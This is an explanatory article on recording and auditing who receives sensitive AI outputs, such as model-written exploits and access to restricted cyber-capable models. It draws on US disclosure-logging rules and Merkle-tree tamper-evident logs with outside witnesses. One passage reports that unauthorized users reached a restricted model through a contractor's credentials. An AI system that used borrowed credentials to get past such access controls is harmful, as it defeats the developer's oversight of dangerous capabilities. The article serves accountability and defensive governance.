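# Recording and auditing who receives sensitive AI outputs

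## What does it mean to trace who received a sensitive AI output?

Some AI models can produce material that would do serious harm in the wrong hands, such as a working attack on a hospital's computers or the design of a pathogen. The same material is often useful to somebody. For example, a software company needs to know about a flaw to repair it. Developers therefore share such material with selected people and organisations, or let selected users run the model that produces it, but each new recipient adds another way for it to leak. Tracing recipients means keeping enough records to establish later who received the material, from whom and when. This usually involves logging each disclosure, recording each time a recipient passes the material on, and having outsiders regularly check both sets of records.

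Most practical experience with AI outputs of this kind comes from software security, where the established procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, the handbook of CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, describes the procedure as gathering reports of flaws from the people who find them, sharing the information with those who need it, and eventually telling the public. The handbook explains that this requires care because knowledge of a flaw helps attackers for as long as the people running the software have no way to fix it. AI models now find flaws in large numbers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models to 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629. Anthropic has therefore told others about more than 4,400 flaws that, as far as it knows,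 have not been fixed.

### A flaw in hospital software

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs its model over the code of a program that nurses use to watch patients' heart monitors from a central desk. On 2 March the model finds a flaw that would let an outsider take control of the program without a password, and it writes an exploit, a short piece of code that uses the flaw to do this. A security researcher at the developer confirms that the exploit works. The next day the developer emails a report containing the exploit to the vendor, the company that makes the program.

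The vendor does not answer. On 2 April the developer sends the same report to a coordinator (an organisation that helps finders and vendors deal with each other) and to a government agency responsible for hospital security. Both steps are realistic. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2026, commits the company to try to involve an outside coordinator when 30 days pass without a reply. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows the company, in certain circumstances, to inform government and other bodies that handle vulnerability information, even without the vendor's consent.

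On 9 April the agency forwards the report to a contractor it has hired to find out how many hospitals run the program. One of the contractor's employees copies the exploit and, on 21 April, posts it on a forum. Two days later, while there is still no patch, a hospital reports a break-in.

What could anyone later establish about the leak? If the developer kept a record, it might look like this:

| Date | Given to | What | Why | On whose authority |
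|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Vendor | Report with exploit | To get the flaw fixed | Head of security research |
| 2 April | Coordinator | Report with exploit | No reply from vendor in 30 days | Head of security research |
| 2 April | Government agency | Report with exploit | Hospitals at risk | General counsel |

The contractor does not appear in these rows. An investigator can learn from them that the exploit left the developer seven weeks before it surfaced and that three organisations had it, but nothing singles out the agency. If anything, the vendor looks more suspicious, because it held the report longest and never replied. The contractor's name is only in the agency's files, if the agency recorded it, and the employee's name is only in the contractor's files. The rows also leave out the developer's own staff, who had the exploit before anyone else.

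It is also possible that no recipient leaked anything and someone else found the same flaw independently. This is plausible, since the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists duplication of an already known issue as one reason for withdrawing a finding.

Microsoft had much the same difficulty in 2025. Its MAPP programme gives security firms details of flaws shortly before the public hears of them. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that members received notice of a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that attackers were at work by 7 July. But a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, and the timing fits a leak by a member about as well as it fits some other route. Microsoft could therefore use its dated list of recipients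 to identify suspects, but not to establish that any of them had leaked the details.

### The terms

The exploit is a *sensitive output*, meaning something a model produced that could cause serious harm if the wrong person had it. The model's ability to find such flaws and write such exploits is a *restricted capability* if the developer limits it to approved users. A *disclosure* is any act that gives a person or organisation a sensitive output or access to a restricted capability. The developer's three emails were disclosures, and giving someone a login to the model would have been one too. A *recipient* is anyone who obtains the output or the access, even if nobody meant them to, so the vendor and the forum's readers are all recipients.

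The table above is a small *dissemination log*, which has one entry per disclosure and records what went to whom, when, why and on whose authority. A *usage log* instead records requests to the model and the model's answers, and links them to an account. The developer's servers write it automatically. In the hospital case, the usage log would contain the 2 March session in which the model wrote the exploit, but nothing about the emails.

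When the agency forwards the report to its contractor, it is doing *onward sharing*, which police rules call secondary dissemination. In an *external audit*, an outside party checks an organisation's records and the conduct behind them. Here, an auditor might compare the developer's three rows with its outgoing mail and ask about any message that has no row.

### Handing over an output, opening a capability

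Somebody decided to send the report, and its contents were fixed at that moment, so one row in a log describes the whole transaction.

Suppose the developer gives the vendor an account on the model instead of emailing a report, roughly as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave its launch partners and over 40 other organisations the use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not plan to release generally. The vendor's engineers run the model on their product for a month and find the heart-monitor flaw and forty others, some in code that other companies' products share. The developer's dissemination log gains a single row, which records that the vendor's account was opened on 3 March. The row is accurate, but it barely helps an investigator who wants to know who had the heart-monitor exploit. The developer could not have written a row for each exploit beforehand, because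 nobody there knew what the model would find.

Joining the usage log to a list of approved users shows who received a sensitive output. For example, the log shows that account 417 obtained an exploit on 14 March, and the list shows that the account belongs to a vendor's testing team. The records needed are ordinary. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a technical report on a testing environment for language models, describes logging each run with the user's identity, the time, a reference to the data and the model version, in a form that an independent auditor can receive.

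The join is only as reliable as the link between an account and a person, which is often weak. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), estimated that thousands of people probably had access to the model across the roughly 40 companies on the list. Many users never log in at all. A company's staff may reach a model through internal tools, autonomous agents or any other system that passes requests along, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out. The "user" in the developer's log may then be a piece of software that hundreds of people use.

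This matters for proposals that treat logging as sufficient. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) usefully separate how capable a system may become from who may obtain a given capability. They would require identity checks, logging and records of origin for the most capable systems, and they conclude that every access is then traceable to an accountable party. This seems right for the organisation that signed the agreement, but it does not follow that every access is traceable to the individual who used the system.

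Toh and Jain also describe when the method fails outright. Once someone downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw that copy. The developer may know who downloaded the file, but it has no log of what the copy produces.

A capability also easily turns back into an object. As soon as the vendor's engineer pastes the exploit into an email, one thing is again going to one addressee, but now the vendor is the discloser and the entry belongs in the vendor's log. Glasswing has moved in this direction. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed its terms so that partners could share findings with outside parties at their own discretion, if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

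### Four questions that run together

Tracing who received a sensitive AI output can mean establishing who was authorised to receive it, who actually received it, who received it next, or whether the record of all this is true. An organisation can answer one of these questions fully without being able to answer the others.

The people who receive a model's outputs may not be the people authorised to receive them, as happened with Mythos Preview. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a handful of people in a private chat group reached the model on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's credentials, and that there was no indication of access beyond the contractor's environment. A list of approved organisations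 would not have included this group, and a usage log alone would have helped little more, since requests made with the contractor's credentials would presumably have looked like the contractor's own.

An authorised recipient can also fail to receive the output. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic counts as reported, maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project) had acknowledged 3,635. For the other 1,452, the company can show that it sent a report but not that anybody read it, though some maintainers may have read it without replying. In the hospital case, if the vendor never opened the report, it becomes a less likely suspect.

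A discloser's own records usually don't show who a recipient passed the material to. Cyber Security News recounts that in 2012 Microsoft expelled the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPtech Technologies from MAPP, its vulnerability-sharing program, for leaking code that exploited a Windows flaw. DPtech was an approved member and had received the code legitimately, so even a fully accurate log of Microsoft's disclosures would not have shown the leak.

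The record can also be unreliable because an entry was wrong from the start, someone altered it later, or nobody made it. A log is *complete* if it contains every disclosure. Completeness is harder to check than accuracy because a missing row leaves nothing to inspect. If a researcher at the developer had also sent the exploit to a friend on 5 March without logging it, the three rows in the table would all be true, but the log would be incomplete.

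Anthropic's published ledger records findings but not who received them. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details that comes out differently if anyone changes them. When the details appear months later, a reader can recompute the code to confirm that they match. The ledger has one entry per finding, with fields for such things as status, severity and (eventually) the affected project, but no field for each party told. Six outside security firms check findings and had reviewed 6,376 of them by November 2026. Together with the 5,087 reports to maintainers, these reviews would fill more than 11,000 entries in a log that listed each recipient of each finding. Anthropic may keep such a log privately.

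Records kept honestly can still contain errors. In its November 2026 update, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, mainly because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of other Anthropic findings. To its credit, the company announced the correction itself. An outsider could not have spotted the error from October's totals alone. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a wider gap of this sort between general calls for traceability and the concrete, tamper-evident logging (built so that later changes show) that organisations would need to demonstrate how they run their models.

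### What tracing is for

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to list and verify, for any item in a system, everything it came from and everything that came from it. Tracing a disclosure therefore means working forward from the report to find everyone who now has it, and backward from the file on the forum to find the copy it came from.

Tracing backward helps with investigation. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists investigation and accountability among the purposes of tools that trace how models and their outputs circulate. In the hospital case, a log at the agency would have let investigators identify the contractor with a single request. Without a log, they have to rely on the memory of someone at the agency.

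Working forward would let the developer tell every holder of the report that the exploit is public, ask them to stop circulating it, and find out whether they passed it on. The developer can close an account within minutes, but it cannot remove an exploit from someone's laptop. Closing accounts can also affect people who were not the target. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company disabled both for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

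Deterrence is the least certain benefit. An employee who knows that the agency has logged his copy has some reason to hesitate before leaking it, but only if he thinks the evidence would lead to him in particular. If the copy is in a folder shared by twenty readers, he has little reason to think so. DPtech leaked even though it had signed a non-disclosure agreement with a company that knew exactly which firms were members.

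A dissemination log also lets reviewers hold the discloser to account, and even the three-row table is detailed enough for this. Reviewers can ask whether the agency needed the working exploit or only a description of the flaw, and why the developer waited the full thirty days when the software monitored heart patients. They can put these questions to the right person because the log records each decision, the stated reason and who took responsibility for it.

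Recording who received an output doesn't prevent a disclosure, though vetting recipients and sending them less both help. If every party in the hospital case had kept flawless records, investigators might have reached the contractor's employee by 22 April. But the exploit would still have been on the forum, and the hospitals would still have been waiting for a patch and then for the time to install it. In its own disclosures, Anthropic generally allows 45 days for installing a patch before it publishes full technical details.

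## How do public bodies record who was given sensitive information?

Police forces, hospitals and intelligence agencies were sharing sensitive information with each other long before AI models produced any. In the United States, several sets of rules govern how they record who received it. The rules cover police files on suspects, criminal records, personal data held by government agencies and health providers, and the names of Americans that intelligence reports leave out. Unlike an exploit, all of this is information about people. But the task resembles the one in the hospital case, because somebody hands over material for a good reason and an investigator may have to reconstruct the handover years later.

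### Files on suspects

American police pool information about people they suspect of crimes, often before they have enough evidence to charge anyone. A leak can warn a suspect or damage someone innocent. A federal rule known as 28 CFR Part 23 governs shared systems of this kind if they run on certain federal grants. The unit that operates such a system is a "project", and a project can serve a single agency or a whole group of them, according to the definitions in NCIRC's *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation*. (NCIRC is the National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center, which publishes the rule and guidance on it.)

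Section 23.20(g) of *Title 28 CFR 23* requires a project to record who received information, why the project released it, and the date of each release outside the project. These are three of the five things in a dissemination log. The section does not expressly require a record of what the project released or who approved the release. If the developer in the hospital case had kept only this minimum, its log would show that the developer sent something to the government agency on 2 April because hospitals were at risk, but not whether it included the working exploit.

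Labels partly make up for this. The same clause requires a project to mark information with its sensitivity, the project's confidence in it, the agency that submitted it and the officials who control it. NCIRC's *System Data Fields to Assist in Complying With 28 CFR Part 23* explains that the submitting officer or agency, or the project itself, chooses the sensitivity and confidence levels when the information is entered, and that the sensitivity level may then limit who can receive it.

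As an exception to this rule, a project may send an assessment of its intelligence to any official or private individual when necessary to avoid imminent danger to life or property. It must still record the release, so an officer who phones a threatened witness has to record the call.

The clause sets no period for keeping the record. It also leaves checking largely to the agencies, since the Bureau of Justice Assistance (2015) advises each agency that runs a system to write its own procedures for dissemination, audit and inspection.

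### Criminal records that move between agencies

NCIRC's *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993) explains that Part 23 does not cover criminal history records. The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) sets separate rules for these records, which bind every organisation that uses the bureau's shared databases, including private contractors. Version 6.1 replaced that edition, version 6.0, in June 2026, but the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) lists no changes to the clause on passing records on.

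The policy treats looking up a record and passing it on separately. An officer who searches the national index of criminal histories must enter a purpose code and, if a manager asks, give a reason for the search. The system also logs the search, which makes this close to a usage log. If the officer's agency then releases the history to another agency, the release counts as secondary dissemination and may need an entry in a different log.

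The clause requires an agency to log the release of a criminal history to another authorised agency only if the receiving agency is not part of its "primary information exchange agreement". It does not require a log entry for criminal justice information that contains no criminal history and falls outside an agreement. Before any release, the agency must also check that the requester works for a body that needs the information, or is a member of the public who may lawfully have it.

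The agreements can form long chains. In an example from the policy, a local police department signs one with the state agency that gives it access and another with the county's IT department, which runs its computers. The county then outsources the work to a local vendor, which signs a standard security addendum. An investigator could use these documents to find every organisation allowed to handle the data, but not to find out which records the vendor's staff had opened. In the hospital case, if the agency and its contractor had been under a standing agreement of this kind, a log that met only the FBI's minimum requirements might have had no entry for 9 April, when the agency forwarded the exploit.

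Mondaq's *FBI Has Updated the Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* describes a self-audit every year and a formal audit every three years under the policy. For continuous monitoring, the FBI also asks agencies to use independent assessors, meaning people who do not assess their own work or act as employees of the organisation under review. An agency can lose its access for misuse, which can also lead to criminal penalties. Auditors may apply an older version of the policy than the current one. Texas, for example, will keep auditing its agencies against version 5.9.5 until the end of March 2027, according to *CJIS Policy & Documents*, a page from the state's Department of Public Safety.

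### Accountings that the person concerned can read

The Privacy Act of 1974 gives people a way to check who has seen their files. Whenever a federal agency discloses a personal record to an outside person or another agency, it must note the date, nature and purpose of the disclosure and the recipient's name and address. The agency must keep this list, called an accounting, for at least five years or for the life of the record, whichever is longer, according to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020).

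The person can ask to see the accounting, except for disclosures made to law-enforcement agencies at their request. If the agency later corrects the record, the Act requires it to tell the earlier recipients listed in the accounting.

The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* explains that agencies do not have to record disclosures made within the agency or under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets members of the public request government documents. The exemption for public requests is easy to defend, since a document that anyone can request has no meaningful list of recipients. Leaving out internal sharing is a more serious omission, because an agency can have tens of thousands of employees and some leaks start with one of them.

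The health-privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.528, extends the idea to private companies. It covers health plans, the clearinghouses that process medical claims, and health providers that bill electronically. Under the rule's text, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a patient can ask any of them for an accounting of disclosures over the previous six years. Each entry gives the date, the recipient's name and (if known) address, a short description of the information, and the purpose. The organisation must also keep a copy of every accounting it provides and record which office handles the requests.

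### Names in intelligence reports

The most detailed of these records covers unmasking, a narrow kind of disclosure. When an American intelligence agency writes a report on a foreign target, it often replaces the name of any US person mentioned with a phrase such as "a named U.S. company". Unmasking is giving the name to an official who reads the report and asks for it.

In January 2018 the White House's *Memorandum for the Director of National Intelligence* (2018) ordered a public policy on these requests. The resulting guidance, ICPG 107.1, came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *Requests for Identities of U.S. Persons in Disseminated Intelligence Reports*, the agency that issued the report must write down:

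- the name or title of the person asking
- which report the request is about
- the name or title of each individual who will receive the identity
- a justification, based on facts, of why each of those individuals needs it for their duties
- the name or title of the official who approved or refused the request

Only the head of an agency, or someone the head has delegated this power to in writing, can approve a request. If the information came from a different agency, that agency must also agree. The records must include refusals and be kept for at least five years.

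The third item covers individuals, whereas the developer's table in the hospital case listed only organisations. If the government agency had needed to list everyone who would see the exploit, it would have had to identify the contractor's staff or ask again later. ODNI counts a request as new if the intended recipients change. One weakness is that "name or title" allows an entry such as "duty officer", a post that several people may hold in the same week.

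In an emergency, an agency can reveal the identity immediately, based on a spoken explanation, and the requester then has five business days to supply the usual details. The guidance allows this when a life is in danger, when important national interests are at risk, or when delay "could negatively impact intelligence activities", a condition an agency could interpret quite broadly.

By 1 March each year, every intelligence agency reports to ODNI and the congressional intelligence committees how many requests it received, approved and denied, broken down by requesting body. ODNI publishes the overall numbers. If a request concerns a member of an incoming president's transition team, the agency's general counsel must agree before the agency releases the name, and senior members of the committees are told of the approval within 14 days.

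### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the record contains | How long it lasts | What needs no entry | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal intelligence, 28 CFR 23.20 | Recipient, reason, date | No period in the clause | Sharing inside the project | Each agency sets its own audit procedures |
| Criminal histories, FBI policy | The clause requires a log but lists no fields | No period in the clause | Releases to agencies within the primary exchange agreement | Self-audit yearly, formal audit every three years |
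| Privacy Act, 5 U.S.C. 552a(c) | Date, nature, purpose, recipient's name and address | Five years or the life of the record, whichever is longer | Sharing inside the agency, freedom-of-information releases | The person in the record, on request |
| Health privacy, 45 CFR 164.528 | Date, recipient, description, purpose | Six years | Treatment, payment, health care operations and some others | The patient, on request |
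| Unmasking, ICPG 107.1 | Requester, report, each recipient, justification, decision-maker | At least five years | Names that the original report already gives | Agency heads approve; Congress and ODNI receive yearly counts |

### What the exceptions leave out

The health rule has the largest gap. A provider does not have to account for disclosures made for treatment, payment or health care operations, which are most of the reasons a medical record leaves a hospital. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's file to a specialist, an insurer and a billing company, and also reports the patient's infection to a public health authority. Only the report to the health authority has to appear in the accounting. The patient would receive an accurate list with one entry and could easily assume it was complete.

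Congress tried to close part of this gap in 2009 by telling the health department to cover these routine disclosures if they went through an electronic health record. The department's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2011), would have given patients a new report of who had opened their electronic records, including the hospital's own staff. Providers objected to the work involved, and in December 2018 the department announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

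The objection has some merit, because a hospital makes these disclosures all day and a clerk who had to write a reason for each one would soon be writing the same reason every time. But computers already record who opens an electronic file, so recording why they opened it takes most of the extra work. A rule could have required an automatic entry for every disclosure and a written reason only for unusual recipients. AI developers are in a similar position, since their systems log usage automatically but staff have to fill in the dissemination logs by hand.

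The other exceptions follow a pattern in which sharing inside the organisation or with an established partner usually goes unrecorded. For example, the U.S. Army's *Procedures for Army Implementation of Intelligence Community Policy Guidance 107.1* (2019) applies its unmasking procedures only to requests from outside army intelligence. Presumably the reasoning is that insiders and partners have already been approved in some way. That makes them less likely to leak, but they also receive far more material than strangers do, and DPtech was an established partner of Microsoft's when it leaked.

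Disclosures can also move to a route that the record does not cover. ICPG 107.1 applies only to names that a report left out, so when an agency prints the name in the original report, no request is needed or recorded. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) gives figures for one agency, the NSA, and one surveillance power, Section 702. Reports that openly named at least one US person rose from 1,243 in 2023 to 2,000 in 2025, while reports that masked at least one fell from 3,099 to 2,423. Anyone who looked only at the unmasking requests would have missed the increase. The NSA has to apply the same need-to-know standard when it prints a name, and the mix of topics may have changed, so the increase does not mean that analysts were avoiding the paperwork.

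### How well the records are kept

The unmasking figures are also the best place to see what published totals can establish. The intelligence agencies reported these numbers for the last three years:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Approved in full or in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 333 | 381 |
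| Pending at year's end | 431 | 184 | 174 |

The columns add up, and the count has grown by about a third in two years. However, the 2025 column lacks one of the 18 agencies, whose numbers ODNI promises to add next year, and ODNI has revised the 2024 column "for accuracy". An agency's requests can therefore be missing from the published total even when the law requires the agency to count them and report them by a fixed date. ODNI discloses the omission, which readers could not work out from the numbers alone.

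The totals are much less useful for judging whether the approvals were sound. Agencies approved about 94 percent of the 2025 requests at least in part and denied fewer than 2 percent outright. Officials may ask only when they have good grounds, or approvers may rarely read the justifications closely. Somebody would have to read a sample of the justifications to tell which. Justice Department lawyers and ODNI staff review the reports in which the NSA shares information about US persons under Section 702 as part of their regular oversight, but the yearly unmasking totals do not include a count of inadequate justifications.

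A total also depends a lot on its unit. ODNI counts a request once even if it covers many names, and it ignores exact repeats. In 2025 the NSA alone revealed 24,487 identities from Section 702 reports in response to specific requests, well above the number of requests all agencies combined received under all surveillance powers. The figure for 2024 was 12,873, and ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers trying to get into US critical infrastructure. Companies count as US persons here, so many of the identities may have belonged to the hackers' targets. If a developer reported "disclosures" without defining the term, one email listing a thousand flaws could count as one disclosure or a thousand, which could hide a similar jump or produce one.

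Public bodies cannot answer some questions about sensitive information because they did not design their records to capture the necessary details. When an NSA report draws on several sources, the agency cannot readily tell which one a US person's name came from. It therefore counts every such report that includes Section 702 material, even if the name came from another source. An AI developer would have the same problem if its security team combined findings from two models and a human researcher in one report without recording the source of each finding.

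None of these totals include disclosures that nobody recorded. The accountings give outsiders some chance of catching such an omission, but only if they already know about the disclosure. For example, if a patient learns from a stranger's letter that he has her file, she can check whether the hospital listed him. The formal audits of criminal-history users could catch more omissions if the auditors started from evidence outside the log.

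### Which features suit AI outputs

Several of these features would work for a developer with little change. The unmasking record is the best model for a report that contains an exploit, because it identifies each recipient and includes a separate justification for each. A developer's version should require every recipient's name, even if it also lists their title. The volume looks manageable, since the intelligence agencies handled over 14,000 written requests in 2025 and Anthropic's log would need roughly 11,000 entries, although the agencies shared the work among many offices.

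The rule for emergencies would also work well for AI developers. In the hospital case, the developer could have sent the exploit to the government agency within the hour and completed the log entry within five business days. The developer would need to mark the entry as unfinished from the start, since otherwise a forgotten entry would look the same as a disclosure that never happened. Part 23's labels could go on the exploit report itself, so that a contractor who opened it would see how sensitive it was and whom to ask before forwarding it. The Privacy Act's retention rule suits exploits better than a fixed number of years, because old hospital equipment may keep running the flawed program long after the vendor has released a patch.

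These methods suit an exploit report better than a restricted capability, because nobody can justify each of a capability's outputs in advance. The FBI's approach is a closer fit for capabilities. It combines automatic logging and a purpose code for each search with a separate entry when the results go to another organisation. A developer that copied this approach should leave out the exemption for partners with an agreement. Every customer of a trusted access programme has an agreement, so the exemption would remove most of the entries.

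Other parts of these regimes depend on public law. Statutes and regulations determine which bodies may receive a criminal history, and an agency that refuses a request can cite them. A developer has to draw up its own list of acceptable recipients, some of whom may be its customers. The FBI's rules are backed by criminal penalties, whereas a company can usually only close an account or sue. Intelligence agencies must send their counts to Congress even when the numbers are unfavorable, but a developer that publishes counts voluntarily can stop at any time.

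The accountings also rely on someone with a personal reason to ask for them. Nobody is the subject of an exploit in the way a patient is the subject of a medical record. The vendor whose product the exploit attacks comes closest, and a developer could promise every vendor a list of who else received the report. The hospitals that run the program have at least as much at stake, but they could not ask for the list because they would not know the exploit existed.

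The law can make private companies keep records of this kind. The health rule does so, and securities law in some countries requires companies to list the people who hold inside information. Hospitals resisted recording their routine disclosures, and AI developers are likely to argue against recording theirs, which are the disclosures to paying customers.

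## What should each entry contain, and how can changes to the log be detected?

An AI developer can take most of the fields for its disclosure log from the rules for police and intelligence records. However, the developer both makes the disclosures and keeps the log, so after a leak it may want to change an embarrassing entry. Outsiders need a way to detect such a change.

### An entry for the hospital report

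In the hospital case, the developer recorded its disclosure to the government agency in one short row. A fuller entry might look like this, with invented names:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 214, 2 April, 14:10 UTC | When the agency could first have had the exploit |
| Item | Report HM-31, version 2, with exploit, plus the file's hash | Exactly which file the developer sent |
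| Sensitivity | Highest grade: working exploit, no patch | How carefully the agency should have handled it |
| Recipient | R. Osei, vulnerability analyst, at the agency | Whom the developer meant to give it to |
| Identity check | Developer phoned Osei through the agency's switchboard | Whether the person at the other end was Osei |
| Purpose | Agency will find and test hospitals that run the program | Whether the agency needed the working exploit |
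| Authorised by | L. Brandt, general counsel | Who answers for the decision |
| Onward sharing | Agency staff on this case only; anyone else needs the developer's written consent | Whether the contractor was allowed to have it |
| Acknowledgement | Osei signed for the file at 15:32, quoting its hash | Whether the file arrived |
| Expiry | Osei deletes the exploit by 1 July, or sooner if a patch comes out | Who should still have a copy |

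An investigator using the original row could have traced the report only to the agency. This row lets the investigator ask Osei who else has the report and show that he had agreed not to give it to a contractor without permission.

The entry is good evidence of who was authorised to receive the report and reasonably good evidence of who did receive it. It is weaker evidence of who received the report next, because the third-from-last and last rows record promises that the agency can break without the developer noticing. The entry alone also can't be used to prove that its contents are true, since the developer could have written all ten rows the day after the leak.

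The hash in the second row identifies the exact version of the report. If the file on the forum has the same hash, it is an unchanged copy of version 2. But the vendor and the coordinator also had version 2, so a match would not show that the file came from the agency.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes recording approvals and waivers as separate log entries, with their reasons and scope, instead of leaving them in emails. Under this scheme, Brandt's approval would go into the log before the report went out. A reviewer could then find reports sent without approval, or approvals that nobody acted on.

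Some fields will be unknown at first, particularly in an emergency. When Anthropic logs a flaw, it writes "null" for any detail it does not know. If it later edits those details, it creates a new entry and marks the old one as withdrawn. A dissemination log could do the same, so that a reader can see both what the developer originally wrote and what it changed.

### An entry for access to a model

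An entry for a restricted capability has no file to identify. If the developer had instead given the vendor an account on its model, the entry might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Model name and version, with the limits on writing exploits switched off |
| Route | Account 417, on the developer's own servers |
| People | Five named engineers, each with a separate login |
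| Permitted use | Testing the vendor's own products |
| Outputs | Where the usage log for account 417 is, and how long the developer keeps it |
| Onward sharing | Findings may go to the owners of affected code; logins may not go to anyone |
| Period | 3 March to 3 June; an extension needs a new entry |

The entry still records the purpose, the authorising person and the identity checks, but a pointer to the usage log replaces the file's hash. If an exploit from the account turns up on a forum, an investigator can follow that pointer to the session that produced it.

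Unlike an emailed report, the grant also changes over time. The log needs a separate entry for each change, such as the vendor adding a sixth engineer or the developer removing another safeguard, and one for closing the account. Otherwise it would record only what the vendor could do on 3 March.

Each entry should record how the user reached the model, because many users reach a restricted model through another company's product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that the model was available in Anthropic's own security product and would soon be in partners' cyber-defence tools. An entry that names only the partner would leave out everyone who uses the partner's tool. The entry should at least name the tool and whoever keeps the list of its users.

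### From one hash to a tree

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, turns "hello" into a 64-character hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody can recover a file from its hash except by guessing its contents and hashing each guess.

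One extra space in an entry produces a different hash, so the developer has to put entries in a standard format before hashing them. Anthropic sorts each record's fields into a set order, removes the spaces between them and always uses the same text encoding.

To protect a whole log, the developer can include the hash of each entry in the next one. If somebody later changes entry 214, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 215. They can update the hash in entry 215, but then entry 215 no longer matches the hash in entry 216, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who recorded the final hash beforehand can tell that the log has changed. Checking an old entry against the final hash is slow, because it requires hashing every entry after it.

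A Merkle tree makes this check much faster. The developer hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. The tree below, for a log with seven entries, follows an example from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification of a system that publicly logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Each label gives the entries that a hash covers:

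```
                  1-7 (root)
                 /          \
              1-4            5-7
             /   \          /   \
          1-2     3-4    5-6     7
          / \     / \    / \
         1   2   3   4  5   6
```

Suppose the disclosure to the agency is entry 4 and an auditor already has the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the developer gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: 3, 1-2 and 5-7. The auditor then does the following:

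1. Hash entry 4.
2. Combine the result with hash 3 to get 3-4.
3. Combine that with 1-2 to get 1-4.
4. Combine that with 5-7 to get a root, and compare it with the root already in hand.

If the two roots match, entry 4 was in the log when the developer calculated the root, and nobody has changed it since. This check is called an *inclusion proof*, and the auditor can do it without seeing any of the other six entries.

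An inclusion proof stays short because each extra level of the tree adds one hash to the proof but doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log of about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the log had four entries on the evening of 2 April, when the developer gave the auditor the root 1-4. Three weeks later it has seven. The developer sends the new root and the hash 5-7, and the auditor checks that 1-4 and 5-7 combine to give the new root. If the developer had rewritten the agency's entry after the leak, this check would fail. Some proofs need more than one hash. Laurie and colleagues give a maximum of log<sub>2</sub> *n*, rounded up, plus one, for a log of *n* entries, which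 is 21 hashes for a million entries.

They describe their tree as essentially the same as the "history tree" that Crosby and Wallach proposed for tamper-evident logs, except in how it handles trees that are not full.

### Outside witnesses

These proofs are useful only if someone other than the developer has a copy of the root. If the developer keeps the only copy, it can change any entry, rebuild the tree in seconds and present the new root as the original.

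Publishing the root helps, but the developer could still keep two logs and show one to its auditor and the other to a regulator. Every proof would verify for both of them. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest certificate log could do this, so they advise treating each log as a trusted third party.

Witnesses reduce the need for that trust. A witness stores the last root it signed, and signs a new one only if the developer supplies a valid consistency proof between the two. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, builds this into website certificates by combining the issuer's signature with signatures from other parties, who check that the log is working correctly and may keep a full copy.

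Witnesses suit a dissemination log because they only need hashes and never learn who has the exploit. They also make backdating difficult. If the developer adds an entry on 24 April but claims to have logged it on 5 March, an auditor can check the roots that witnesses signed in March and find that none covers it. The scheme fails if the witnesses collude with the developer or if auditors accept roots that no witness has signed. Witnesses also can't tell whether an entry was true when the developer wrote it.

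### Audit trails built for AI

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* comes with an open-source Python library that adds tamper-evident records to ordinary model development. The records cover a model's life from training data to deployment, so they would help a bank find out which version of a chatbot gave a customer bad advice. The library was not designed to record who received an exploit, but its approval entries would also be useful in a log that does.

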